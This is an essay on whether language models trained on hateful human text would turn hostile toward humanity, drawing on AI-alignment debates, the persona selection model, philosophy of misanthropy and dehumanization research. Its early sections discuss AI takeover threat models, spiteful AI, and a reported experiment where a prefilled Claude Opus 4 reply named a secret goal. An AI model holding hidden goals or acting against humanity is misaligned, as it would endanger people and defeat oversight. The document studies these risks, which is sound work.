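# Hostility toward particular human groups and attitudes toward humanity as a whole

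## Why does it matter whom hostile text is aimed at?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write by predicting how a piece of text continues. They learn from an enormous body of writing called the pretraining corpus. Much of it comes from the web, where people are often cruel about one another, so it contains racism, sexism, sectarian contempt and plain abuse. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI want to know how such a system would regard human beings in general. Whether a system that learns from human hatred will end up hating humans depends on whom that hatred is aimed at.

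"Immigrants are vermin" and "Humans are vermin" apply the same insult to different targets. Whoever wrote the first sentence almost certainly thinks some other group, such as natives or citizens, is better and is complaining on its behalf. A reader could learn from it both whom to despise and whom to defend. The second sentence insults all humans, including the writer unless the line belongs to an alien or a robot in a story, so it gives the reader no human group to defend.

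Group-directed hostility is hatred, contempt or ill will toward some humans because of a group they belong to or that others place them in. Misanthropy is a negative judgement of humankind as a whole, with or without hatred. Dehumanization means describing or treating a person or group as less than fully human. A speaker's ingroup is the group they count as "us", and an outgroup is a group they count as "them". A stance toward humanity is any favourable, unfavourable or indifferent attitude toward humans in general.

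Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton make a similar distinction for AI systems in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They define a spiteful agent as one with an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. Generalized spite is aimed at other agents in general, group-specific spite only at those associated with a particular group, and vengefulness only at those who seem to have done wrong. The three researchers note that in humans, a general and unconditional wish to do great harm to others is rare, while the wish to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous. A willingness to do great harm to outgroups is more widespread than generalized spite, and seems to have played a large part in genocides. These brief notes on the psychology literature concern people, and the kinds of spite could appear in different proportions in what people write. Still, if the notes are roughly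 right, we can learn little from someone who hates an outgroup about what it would be like to hate everyone.

### The dispute over inherited kindness

The worry that AI might inherit human hostility is part of an older argument about whether it would inherit human kindness. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an AI which took control of the world might well care about humans a little. He defines kindness minimally, as a willingness to spend some tiny share of one's resources on giving weaker beings what they want. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth of theirs this way, even on creatures that can do nothing in return. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind. Lists of the accidents that made humans kind, such as the need to trade favours or the use of empathy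 to predict other people, do not persuade him. He replies that AI training has accidents of its own, some of which seem to favour kindness, since models learn by imitating humans, who are known to be kind, and do well in training by being kind to humans. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about one half. His argument also set aside the possibility of spite, although he added that he saw little in training that would select for it.

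Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think this hope is an illusion. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that picks up from its training corpus a preference for "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI could satisfy that preference in a great many ways, most of which humans would dislike. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might serve people's spite and vengeance as faithfully as their love. Or it might preserve humans only after some editing, much as people who love nature might edit out the mosquitoes that kill children. Christiano answered this kind of worry by saying that ordinary people try something else when they find that a creature hates their help. Soares conceded in their exchange that he had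 come to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep humans around and warp them, though he did not find that comforting.

A footnote in If Anyone Builds It points out that the hopeful story needs an AI with a bias toward the preferences humans speak fondly of, since otherwise it would care about Hell about as much as Heaven. Other critics have told Christiano more bluntly that if a sliver of an AI's preferences could be kindness because humans are kind, another sliver could be pleasure in an enemy's suffering or in arbitrary power, because humans have those tastes too. A further objection is that human kindness depends heavily on whom people count as their own, and has often been zero toward everyone else. An AI that can imitate any human could imitate someone who organises a massacre as well as a saint.

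These replies do damage Christiano's argument if it rests on imitation alone, but they also make it harder to predict hatred from human text. If reading human text is enough to give a model some kindness, it should be enough to give it some cruelty, and if it fails for one it should probably fail for the other. If Anyone Builds It, in *If AIs are trained on human data*, argues that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts but does not help much. A model learns facts about the words "love" and "kindness" because those facts help it predict text, and it does not follow that the model will steer toward love and kindness in the sense people intend. The same could be said of "contempt", so a pessimist who accepts this argument can no longer rely much on hateful text and has to find the danger somewhere else.

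Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI could destroy humanity out of indifference, without hating it. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would still destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, calculates how much energy an AI would give up by sparing us. Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the area around the Sun, so a superintelligence that enclosed the Sun to collect its energy could leave a gap for Earth and lose only that fraction. The same fraction of the 170 billion dollars that Yudkowsky attributes to the businessman Bernard Arnault is $77, yet Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who could use it, because he would have to want to. Keeping every human body running takes about 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight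 that already falls on Earth, so even an AI that cared only slightly, in the right way, could keep us alive with little energy. The argument assumes that some AI would go after all the energy it could get, which Yudkowsky defends separately, but it does not assume any ill will. Removing every insult from a corpus would therefore do nothing to rule out an indifferent AI, and finding no hatred in a model would not show that it cared.

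### An inference with two meanings of "humans"

Nobody in this dispute sets out the argument from hateful text in full. Written out, it would go something like this:

1. The text that trains language models contains much hostility.
2. The targets of that hostility are humans.
3. Models acquire the attitudes that their training text expresses.
4. So a model would be hostile to humans, that is, to humanity.

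There is little serious doubt that training text contains much hostility, and corpus audits have tried to measure how much. But the argument uses the word "humans" in two senses. Its premise, that the targets of the hostility are humans, is true only in the sense that each insult is aimed at some humans, such as immigrants, women, or members of a rival sect. Its conclusion, that a model would be hostile to humans, is about humans in general.

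Hostility toward a group of people is not necessarily hostility toward humanity, though the two are easy to confuse because every member of the group is human. Similarly, all the defendants in malpractice suits are doctors, but it would be strange to conclude that the plaintiffs are against doctors in general, and some of them are presumably suing on another doctor's advice. A person who calls immigrants vermin objects to them as immigrants, and the insult, if anything, denies that they are human.

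If "humans" means "some humans" throughout, the premises support only the conclusion that a model would be hostile to some humans. A model that treats job applicants worse because of their surnames does real harm, and developers have good reason to prevent it. But hostility toward some humans is a different problem from hostility toward the whole species, and evidence of the first is not by itself evidence of the second.

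The argument needs a further premise to reach a conclusion about humanity as a whole, namely that a model hostile to some groups of humans is hostile to humans as such. This isn't true as a matter of logic, since a xenophobe can despise foreigners and still be willing to die for his countrymen. It might still be true of language models. Contempt for many separate groups might merge inside a network into something more general. Or a model might not belong with any of the groups in its training text, and might come to treat them all as "them". Each possibility would need its own evidence, which a count of insults in a corpus cannot provide. One could also omit the premise and look for text that targets humankind itself. Racism and sexism would then no longer be relevant to the argument, which would depend on how much misanthropy people write and what models learn from it.

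### How a model takes up attitudes from text

Even once the meaning of "humans" is clear, the claim that models acquire the attitudes in their training text is too simple. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the process as researchers at the AI company Anthropic see it. In pretraining, a model receives the opening of a document, such as a news story, a piece of code or a forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

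Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks and colleagues show a short story that a base model completed. Linda wants a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job that he is quietly pursuing himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write that, a model needs some representation of what Linda and David each want and what David is hiding. Over billions of training documents, it learns many such characters, or personas, each with its own traits and loyalties.

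It makes little sense to ask what a base model thinks of immigrants, because it should continue a nativist thread with nativism and a refugee charity's newsletter with sympathy. It has learned both attitudes in the sense that it can write either, much as a novelist can write a bigot without being one. This already weakens the inference from hostile training text to a hostile model, since a corpus full of hostility would yield a model that is good at writing hostile people, and it would take something more to make hostility the model's usual manner.

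A chatbot's usual manner comes from post-training. Developers lay the text out as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and have the model write the Assistant's part. This can produce a crude assistant without further training. In 2021, as Marks and colleagues describe, Askell and colleagues got one by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. Developers now also train the model itself, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. According to the persona selection account, this refines a character the model could already play. When people ask whether a chatbot dislikes humans, they are mostly asking about that character.

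There is some evidence that a model uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for the people in its training text. Marks and colleagues report work by Templeton and colleagues on features, which are patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Certain features are strongly active when a model processes text about humans being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When the researchers artificially strengthened those features, the Assistant showed the same traits. Hostility learned from human text could presumably be available to the Assistant in the same way, though these experiments don't show that the Assistant would express it without such intervention.

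Text that describes the Assistant can shape it more directly. Marks and colleagues report that Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so. In another case, researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a thought about the need to hide its secret goal, and the model continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive of dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had rewarded any such goal, and think the model drew on the AI characters in its corpus. The prompt was leading, however, because it already included the idea that the model had a secret goal.

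Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a piece of post-training by asking what sort of character would give the reply being trained, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. A xenophobe, a person who identifies with a country, would say "Immigrants are vermin". A misanthrope or a villainous machine would say "Humans are vermin", and such a machine is much closer to what the Assistant is supposed to be. A model can learn about the writer from an insult between two humans on a forum, but it learns very little about how an AI assistant behaves. A small amount of text about machines that despise humankind may therefore affect a model's stance toward humanity more than a large amount of text in which humans despise each other. This is a guess based on the theory, and the Pangolin result supports it only indirectly.

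The theory may be incomplete. Anthropic is confident that it explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency that belongs to no persona. It also expects that longer and more intensive post-training could make future systems less persona-like. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme pictures. In one, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulated person and has no goals of its own. In the other, the model is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons nobody can understand. If the first picture is better, the Assistant's attitude toward humans is the one that matters, and researchers can study it by watching what the Assistant does. If the second is better, the Assistant's friendliness or hatred would be poor evidence about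 the creature behind it.

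## Does hostility toward many groups add up to hostility toward humanity?

The argument from hateful text depends on a step from hostility toward particular groups to hostility toward people in general. The simplest step would be to add the groups up. Between them, people on the web insult immigrants and natives, women and men, Catholics, Protestants and atheists. Together these groups include nearly everyone, so the text as a whole can seem hostile to nearly everyone.

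A large body of writing could contain attacks on every human group without containing a single writer who was against them all. Similarly, every guest at a party could have an enemy in the room without anyone there disliking all the guests, since each guest might have one enemy and thirty friends.

Even within one person, attitudes to the parts of something don't reliably add up to an attitude to the whole. A voter can dislike every party in parliament and still be glad that the country has a parliament. A nurse can despise the hospital she works for as an institution but like everyone who works there. Logicians call it the fallacy of composition to assume that what is true of the parts must be true of the whole, and the fallacy of division to assume the reverse. Someone might reply that humanity is just all the people there are, without the organisation of a parliament or a hospital. In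 that case, a person's attitudes to groups might add up to an attitude to humanity, as the weights of parts add up to the weight of the whole.

### A sum with four groups

Suppose a world has four groups of equal size, and the members of each group rate all four, including their own, on a scale where positive numbers mean liking and negative numbers mean hostility. For simplicity, everyone in a group gives the same ratings. That makes sixteen ratings, four of the rater's own group and twelve of other groups. If every group likes itself and is hostile to the other three, twelve of the sixteen ratings are hostile, however strong or weak the feelings are.

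| Rating of own group | Rating of each other group | Hostile ratings | Sum of all ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 12 of 16 | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |
| +3 | −0.5 | 12 of 16 | 12 − 6 = +6 | +0.375 |
| +1 | −1 | 12 of 16 | 4 − 12 = −8 | −0.5 |

In every row, 75% of the ratings are hostile. That share alone doesn't determine whether the average is positive, negative or zero, because the average also depends on how strong the hostility is and how much people like their own side.

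Loyalty to one's own group does not necessarily cancel out hostility toward others. If there are *n* groups, and people rate their own +*a* and every other −*b*, their average rating is (*a* − (*n* − 1)*b*) / *n*. With four groups, the average is positive only if people like their own group more than three times as strongly as they dislike each of the others. With ten groups, the ratio must be more than nine. But the formula assumes that people are hostile to every group except their own. If people in each of the ten groups hate one rival and are indifferent to the other eight, the average is (*a* − *b*) / 10, which is positive whenever they like their own group more than they hate the rival.

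These averages are also not judgements about humanity, because nobody in the example rated humans. When people rate their own group +1 and the other three −1, each person's ratings average −0.5. Yet the same person might rate humans favourably, thinking first of their own people or of something all four groups have in common, such as caring for their children. Many insults are also comparisons. Someone who calls foreigners lazier than natives hasn't said how lazy humans are, and one group can be lazier than another even if both work hard.

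### Hating "man" and loving John

In September 1725 Jonathan Swift, who was finishing *Gulliver's Travels*, wrote to the poet Alexander Pope that he had always hated "all nations, professions, and communities" and loved only individuals. He hated the tribe of lawyers but loved a certain counsellor and a certain judge. He felt the same about physicians, soldiers, the English, the Scots and the French. He hated "that animal called man" most of all, although he heartily loved John, Peter and Thomas. He added that he would burn his book if the world had a dozen men like their friend Dr Arbuthnot.

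In *Misanthropy and the Hatred of Humanity* (2020), the philosopher Ian James Kidd uses Swift's remark to argue that misanthropy "does not distribute over individuals". A misanthrope condemns something collective, such as humanity or human ways of life, and this does not automatically give him a reason to harm any particular person. Norlock's *Misanthropy and Misanthropes* (2021) helps explain how this condemnation could stay collective. Norlock draws on the philosopher Claudia Card, who pointed out that an institution can do intolerable harm just by working normally. Many ordinary people keep it going, each with little power to change it, and perhaps none of them acts from malice. Someone could hold humanity responsible for such evils and still struggle to say which humans were to blame.

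Other accounts tie the judgement of humanity more closely to individuals. According to Halwani (2024), in *Virtuous Misanthropes*, Toby Svoboda takes misanthropy to be the belief that human beings are bad. Such a generalisation can still hold despite exceptions, just as the Dutch are tall though plenty of Dutch people are short. But it could hardly hold if every case were an exception. If Swift had loved everyone he met, Pope would have had good reason to doubt that Swift hated man.

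Swift professed both group hatred and misanthropy in the same paragraph, which makes him a difficult case for anyone who wants to separate the two. But he claimed to hate all groups, and hinted that this included the clergy, his own profession, so he was not hating some groups on behalf of another. A person who hates every group, including his own, may well hate humanity too. We can infer little from his case about the far more familiar person who hates several groups and is devoted to one.

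It is also unclear how far Swift meant it. Two months later he told Pope, "I do not hate mankind". Other people hated mankind, he said, because they expected humans to be reasonable and were angry when they weren't. Swift thought humans were merely capable of reason. He was no angrier with Robert Walpole, the chief minister, than with a kite that had flown off with one of his chickens, though he was pleased when a servant shot the kite. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Phaedo* that people become misanthropes by trusting others and being repeatedly let down. He thought misanthropes forget how few people are either very good or very bad.

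### Misanthropy with and without hatred

The Oxford English Dictionary defines misanthropy as hatred of mankind. In *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd (2021) rejects this as too narrow and defines it as systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind "as it has come to be". He follows David Cooper, who treats misanthropy in *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) as a verdict that human life is full of moral and other failings. Cooper's main evidence is what people do to animals. A person can reach this verdict without feeling any particular emotion or holding a theory of human nature. Someone could agree with Rousseau that people were peaceable until civilised society corrupted them, and still condemn what they have become.

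Only one of the types of misanthrope that Kidd describes is defined by a wish to harm people. Immanuel Kant, in his lectures on ethics, called this figure the enemy of mankind. The enemy dislikes people and wants to destroy their welfare. The fugitive from mankind avoids people because he expects all of them to harm him. He does not like them, but he does not hate them either, and he even wishes some of them well. Kant thought the enemy hateful and the fugitive contemptible. He was gentler toward a benevolent person who no longer enjoys human company after long and sad experience, and he thought "misanthropy" a very improper name for this condition.

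According to Kidd, Kant tied emotions too closely to conduct, since a frightened person may attack and a hateful one may walk away. Kidd instead sorts misanthropes by what they do, and adds two types to Kant's. The activist responds to the dreadful state of humankind with large projects to reform it. Kidd's example is Confucius, who taught anyone willing to learn, gathered disciples and looked for rulers who might take his advice. In the *Analects*, a gatekeeper describes Confucius as a man who keeps trying to do what he knows is impossible. The quietist doubts that grand reforms can work and tries to live inconspicuously among people without adopting their ambitions, as Kidd thinks the Daoist philosopher Zhuangzi did.

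If Confucius was a misanthrope, a label Kidd admits may seem odd, then a person can have a very low opinion of humanity and still spend his life working on its behalf. Halwani reaches a similar conclusion by comparing a misanthrope to a teacher whose student keeps failing. The teacher can attribute the failures to laziness and condemn the student, or to weakness and want to help. The belief that humanity has failed supports either response, so it doesn't reliably predict how someone will treat people.

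Norlock objects that a definition this broad would make a misanthrope of almost any adult who watches the news and exclaims that people are awful. Norlock would apply the word only to someone whose whole outlook is governed by that judgment, much as the philosopher Kate Manne reserves "misogynist" for people whose misogyny is unusually extreme and consistent. This seems sensible, and it suggests some caution in interpreting what people write. Someone who comments "I hate people" under a news story has had a misanthropic thought, but we may never learn whether it reflects their whole outlook.

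### Who has the vices

Misanthropes and people who hate a particular group often complain about the same things, such as greed, cruelty and treachery, but they disagree about who is guilty. Kidd explains that a list of human vices does not establish misanthropy, because a critic can accept the whole list but blame psychopaths, or abnormal conditions such as civil war, rather than humankind at large. Kidd calls such replies confinement strategies. To defeat them, a misanthrope has to show that the failings are ubiquitous (found almost everywhere) and entrenched (not removable with a little moral effort). Halwani accordingly stresses that these failings occur across cultures, classes, races and sexes.

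Bigots attribute common human failings mainly to particular groups. A man who says that some minority is greedy usually means that his own people are not, or are much less so. If he came to believe that everyone was equally greedy, he would have a reason to think worse of humanity, but he would lose his complaint against the minority. In *Philosophical Misanthropy*, Kidd (2020) lists among the open questions whether it is fair to condemn humanity rather than specific groups. That question would hardly arise if condemning the groups already amounted to condemning humanity.

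A person can still be hostile both to particular groups and to humanity as a whole. Kidd notes that Schopenhauer attributed egoism to everyone, malice to most people and cruelty to many. A misanthrope could therefore think that all humans are bad and some groups are worse, but would need one argument about what everybody shares and another about what sets those groups apart.

Group hatred can also serve as evidence for misanthropy. In Halwani's summary of Cooper's catalogue of human failings, the first cluster includes hatred, malevolence and vengefulness, and another includes prejudice. Kant's list of vices includes a propensity to enmity against people outside the family. A reader who shared none of the hatred in a large body of text might therefore form a low opinion of humans because humans had written it. Her misanthropy would come from disapproving of the racists. This seems to me a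 better argument than adding up their hostilities toward different groups, but it is not enough by itself to support a judgment about humanity. The reader would still have to believe that hatred is ubiquitous and entrenched, and any kindness in the same text would be evidence against her conclusion.

### Whether a misanthrope must hate himself

Unlike someone who condemns foreigners, a misanthrope belongs to the group he condemns. The literary scholar Andrew Gibson argues that misanthropy is therefore impossible, because a misanthrope would have to hate himself, which Gibson regards as a contradiction. Kidd replies that self-hatred is common and that Gibson never explains why it should be impossible. Gibson also assumes that hating humanity means hating every human, which Swift's affection for John, Peter and Thomas gives us reason to doubt.

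A misanthrope has to decide what to say about himself, though Gibson has not shown that misanthropy is incoherent. Alceste, the hero of Molière's play *The Misanthrope* (1666), says he hates all men, some for being wicked and the rest for putting up with the wicked. Kidd observes that he leaves himself out. His misanthropy then begins to resemble hostility toward an outgroup, with a very small ingroup that includes himself.

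It is also doubtful that many people hate everybody, though it is logically possible. Daily Philosophy's *Misanthropes* mentions an Anglican preacher who asked whether anyone really could. Macé and colleagues' notes on human spite suggest that such people are at least uncommon.

### How a particular hatred can spread

A person can move from one hatred to another without any valid argument. The political theorist Judith Shklar, in *Ordinary Vices* (1984), thought this a serious danger. She describes some misanthropes as calm, like the essayist Montaigne, but her violent misanthrope is angry, and his hatred, unless checked, grows to include all mankind and even himself. As Kidd summarises her warning, a legitimate frustration with some person or group can quickly turn into "diffuse contempt" for everyone, which can inspire and justify violence. The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly feared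 that a sincere hatred of human failings could become a misanthropy that itself caused cruelty.

Pope had made the point more cheerfully in his reply to Swift, writing that nobody would believe a man could care for a hundred thousand people if he had never cared for one. If love of the many grows out of love for a few, contempt for the many may also grow out of contempt for a few. Hating a group would still differ from hating humanity, but a person might move from one to the other.

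Shklar's examples suggest when a narrower hatred is likely to become misanthropy. Shakespeare's Timon of Athens begins by hating a single vice, cruelty. In *Judith Shklar's Subversive Genealogies*, Gambino (2018) explains why Shklar thought that people who hate cruelty above all else often become misanthropes. They accept no religious or political excuse for it, so they turn against many of the authorities that other people respect. They side with the victims, but then find that victims may become tormentors when they get the chance. After seeing this often enough, they struggle to find anyone to side with.

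Hatred of a vice can spread to anyone, because anyone may turn out to have it, whereas hatred of foreigners for being foreign is unlikely to spread to the hater's own people. Many hatreds combine the two. Someone may hate a rival sect partly because he believes it tortures prisoners, and then learn that his own sect does too. He could deny or excuse the torture and stay loyal, or he could stop making an exception for his own side, which would move him toward Shklar's diffuse contempt. Her warning therefore applies most clearly to people who lose faith in their own group.

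Timon and Alceste make it easy to understand how hostility toward some people can become hostility toward humanity, but they are characters in plays, so they don't show that this is common. Surveys can measure whether people who dislike many groups also tend to dislike humanity.

Kidd gives three reasons why the slide is not automatic, although they mostly concern its later stage, from misanthropy to hatred and violence. The misanthrope condemns humanity collectively, which does not justify attacks on individuals. Misanthropy also has many sources besides hatred, including sadness and disappointment. And a misanthrope may have other commitments that restrain him, such as a belief in human dignity or a taste for a pleasant life. Alceste's friend Philinte agrees that humanity is a disgrace but gets along with people anyway. Kidd goes too far when he accuses Shklar of thinking that misanthropy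 inevitably leads to violence, since she herself described calm misanthropes.

His point about other commitments also applies to the earlier stage. The loyalty that makes a xenophobe dangerous to outsiders may also keep him from despising everyone. A single friendship was enough to keep Montaigne from doing so. Morgan and Kidd (2023), in *Why Misanthropy?*, discuss his attachment to Étienne de La Boétie as a last guard against total misanthropy. Shklar writes that when Montaigne's disdain for people made even his essays seem futile, remembering his dead friend would restore him.

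## Does dehumanizing a group imply a low or a high view of humanity?

The crudest contempt for a group appears to depend on a rather high opinion of humanity. A person who calls immigrants vermin seems to be lowering their status by denying that they are human. This would hardly be an insult if he sincerely believed that humans were no better than vermin.

The argument that calling immigrants "vermin" implies a high view of humanity depends on the speaker really ranking them below humans, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about how often people who talk this way mean it. It also depends on the word being insulting because it ranks immigrants below humans, when it might be insulting simply because vermin are disgusting.

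### What dehumanizers deny

The psychologist Nick Haslam and his colleagues began by asking people what makes someone human. Participants rated a list of attributes on how far each one set humans apart from other species and on how characteristic it was of humans, as Harriet Over describes in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*. Civility, refinement, moral sensibility, rationality and maturity stood out in the first set of ratings. Emotional responsiveness, warmth, openness, agency and depth stood out in the second.

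Haslam inferred that there are two forms of dehumanization. Denying people the first set of attributes likens them to animals, as when a colonial official calls villagers savages, while denying them the second likens them to machines, as when a patient complains that the surgeons are robots. The denial is usually a matter of degree. The attributes in both sets are mostly positive, so a group rated low on either is seen as falling short of something good.

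Leyens and fellow psychologists looked for a subtler bias, which they called infrahumanization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025), people tend to think that animals feel fear and pleasure but that only humans feel guilt and nostalgia. In separate studies, participants rated how much various groups felt such emotions, presumably without noticing that their answers measured dehumanization. They typically attributed more of the emotions considered uniquely human to their own group.

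In *Real Dehumanization* (2025), the philosopher David Livingstone Smith thinks that the main psychological accounts do not fit the central cases. The Nazis accused Jews of conspiring to rule the world, so they did not think that Jews lacked agency. For Smith, to dehumanize people is to conceive of them as creatures that by nature have less intrinsic value than human beings. Such creatures may still have unusual strength or intelligence.

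Smith also thinks that people who believe a group is subhuman never completely stop believing that its members are human. We automatically see a human when another person stands in front of us, but we also defer to supposed experts, much as we believe a physicist who says that a solid chair is mostly empty space. If the experts say that some group only looks human, a person may end up believing both that its members are human and that they are not. Smith compares a group seen this way to a werewolf, which is more horrifying than a wolf because it is also a man. He concludes that someone who seems to regard others as nothing more than animals is probably not dehumanizing them.

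Researchers measuring open dehumanization most often use the Ascent of Man scale, which Kteily and colleagues introduced in 2015. A respondent sees five silhouettes, from an ancestor on all fours to a fully upright human, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how evolved a group seems. The top of the scale represents full humanity, so she can rate her compatriots at 95 and a foreign group at 60, but she can't use the slider to condemn humankind. A misanthrope who thought everyone was dreadful because they were fully human could give every group 100.

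Respondents seem to treat humanness partly as a rank. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) describes cross-cultural research in which every sample felt more negative toward outgroups than toward its own group, but several rated high-status outgroups as equally human or more human than their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions some evidence that believing humans are superior to animals encourages dehumanization. Both findings fit the idea that people who call others animals think highly of humans.

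### Whether perpetrators know that their victims are human

In *The Root of All Cruelty?*, an essay for The New Yorker, Paul Bloom (2017) describes an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which soldiers hunt people called roaches. Brain implants make the roaches look monstrous to the soldiers and turn their pleas for mercy into squeaks. The episode takes the usual theory of dehumanization literally, since the soldiers can kill because they don't see people. Bloom thinks the truth about real violence is worse, and that moral norms often motivate it.

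The philosopher Kate Manne argues that being recognised as human can be dangerous. In a passage from *Down Girl* quoted by the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, she writes that the capacities we share with other people make them relatable but also "potentially dangerous and threatening in ways only a human being can be", because a being with reason and judgment can also coerce, manipulate, humiliate or shame you. Elsewhere she notes that only a human can sensibly be thought a rival, a usurper or a traitor. On this view, a misogynist recognises that women are human, and he may resent a colleague precisely because she is a person who could win the promotion he wanted.

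Over finds the same recognition in propaganda. Hermann Esser's *The Jewish World Plague* (1939) calls Jews weeds, parasites and worms, but also swindlers, thieves, beggars and deceivers, which are terms for people. Perpetrators also do things to their victims that would make no sense with animals, such as humiliating them in public as a warning to others in their group or forcing them to watch those others die. Lynch mobs in the United States often claimed to be bringing the guilty to justice, which implied that their victims were morally responsible.

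Over also doubts that being thought less than human is enough to put people in danger. Families cherish babies, who have little refinement or maturity. They also cherish pets, which are not human at all, and even Hitler adored his dogs.

If Over is right about animal insults, calling people "vermin" is weaker evidence of the speaker's view of humanity than it first seemed. She observes that continually calling a group dolphins or pandas would be bizarre but not particularly offensive. "Rat" is offensive because people associate rats with disease and contamination. A speaker who uses it therefore needs a low opinion of rats, but not necessarily a high opinion of humans. People even choose unpleasant animals to represent themselves when they like the associations. The Gadsden flag of the American Revolution portrayed Americans as a rattlesnake ready to bite the British.

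Over also questions whether the ordinary idea of a human is as flattering as Haslam's lists suggest. The features that seem typical of a category depend on what it is compared with. Over predicts that if Haslam had asked people how humans differ from angels, they would have mentioned greed, jealousy, laziness and spite. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reject her critique as an attack on a straw man. One of their replies is that spite and disloyalty are evaluations of people rather than human traits, but the difference seems slight.

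Over's *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* proposes testing this by asking people about nasty human traits, such as spite, as well as nice ones, such as warmth. People who see an outgroup as less human should attribute less of both to it, while people who simply prefer their own group should attribute less warmth and more spite to it. Enock, Over and colleagues have presented evidence for the second pattern, although Vaes disputes their criticism. Over's point also applies to guilt, which people supposedly attribute less to outgroups. Guilt is unpleasant, but people who feel it seem nicer than people who don't, so denying that outsiders feel it may be just another way to think badly of them.

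This is a serious problem for the subtle measures of dehumanization. It matters less for the Ascent of Man scale, because someone who places a group near the ape end has given an opinion about its humanity, whether or not she also thinks the group is spiteful. But she may not have meant that opinion literally.

### Believing two things at once

In 1993 a mob in Hadareni, Romania, killed three Roma men and destroyed 13 Roma homes. A participant named Maria told *The Independent* that Roma were "not really people", and then that they were "criminals, sub-human, vermin". Only people can be criminals, so Manne and other sceptics would take "vermin" as abuse and conclude that Maria knew her victims were human. Smith thinks she believed both that they were human and that they were subhuman, and that the sceptics assume people are more consistent than they are.

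Smith partly answers the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who doubted that slaveowners really thought their slaves were not human. Cavell remarked that a slaveowner who wants a black hand to serve him at table would not be satisfied with a paw. Smith replies that people who deny others' humanity rarely deny that those others look human. Nazis, for example, made Jews wear a yellow star because they could not easily tell Jews from "Aryans". This answers Cavell's point about the hand, but Cavell also mentioned the slaveowner's jealousies, disappointments and punishments. To explain those, Smith still has to say that the slaveowner held contradictory beliefs.

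Smith's best evidence is testimony from perpetrators. Wilhelm Bayer, a paediatrician, ran a hospital in Hamburg where the Nazis killed children with cognitive disabilities. He was charged after the war with crimes against humanity over 56 deaths, and objected that such a crime could only be committed against people and that his patients did not qualify as human beings. Bayer had a legal motive for saying this. But Werner Catel, another paediatrician from the same killing programme, told *Der Spiegel* in 1964 that such children would never become human, and he was still arguing for killing them, which makes his statement hard to dismiss as a legal tactic. Smith concedes that most examples involving race are less clear, though a participant in the Rwandan genocide claimed that the killers had not known that Tutsi were human beings.

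The philosopher Ben Phillips, whose studies the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that people have two concepts of humanness. One is membership of the species, and the other is an ideal of the "true" human, who is deeply committed to good moral values. People tend to agree, for example, that serial killers are biologically human but not true humans. A Nazi who treated Jews as members of the species could therefore have sincerely denied that they were human in the moral sense, without contradicting himself.

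Kronfeldner (2024), in *The Mirage of a 'Paradox' of Dehumanization*, also thinks the apparent contradiction comes from conflating different things. She distinguishes thinking of people as less than human from depicting them that way. This matters when reading insults on the web, because a written insult is direct evidence only of the depiction.

### Whether dehumanization is only strong dislike

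Some sceptics suspect that people who rate a group as close to apes are just using the scale they are given to express hatred. Landry and colleagues tested this in three studies. They first combined the results of 120 existing studies, which had 128,022 participants in total, to see how well dehumanization and dislike each predicted support for violence.

Most of the dehumanization results came from the Ascent of Man scale. According to the *Supplemental Material for The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, 44% came from that scale alone and 29% from combining it with ratings of animal-like traits such as "savage". In other studies, participants chose words for a group from a list that included "mongrel" and "citizen", or rated how truly human the group was. The measures of dislike included cold feelings, anger, hatred, and racist or sexist attitudes.

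Support for violence correlated with dehumanization at .35 and with dislike at .16, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Dehumanization and dislike correlated with each other at .40, so they overlap but are far from identical. Landry and colleagues also estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. The standardized effect of dehumanization was .30, with a 95% confidence interval from .21 to .42. The effect of dislike fell to .04, which they could not distinguish from zero.

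The comparison somewhat understated the link between dislike and support for violence, because about 63% of the dislike results measured only general negative feeling, such as coldness toward a group, which correlated with support for violence at just .09. The correlation was .25 for intense emotions and .33 for prejudiced attitudes, nearly as high as for dehumanization. The comparison also drew nearly all its data from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany.

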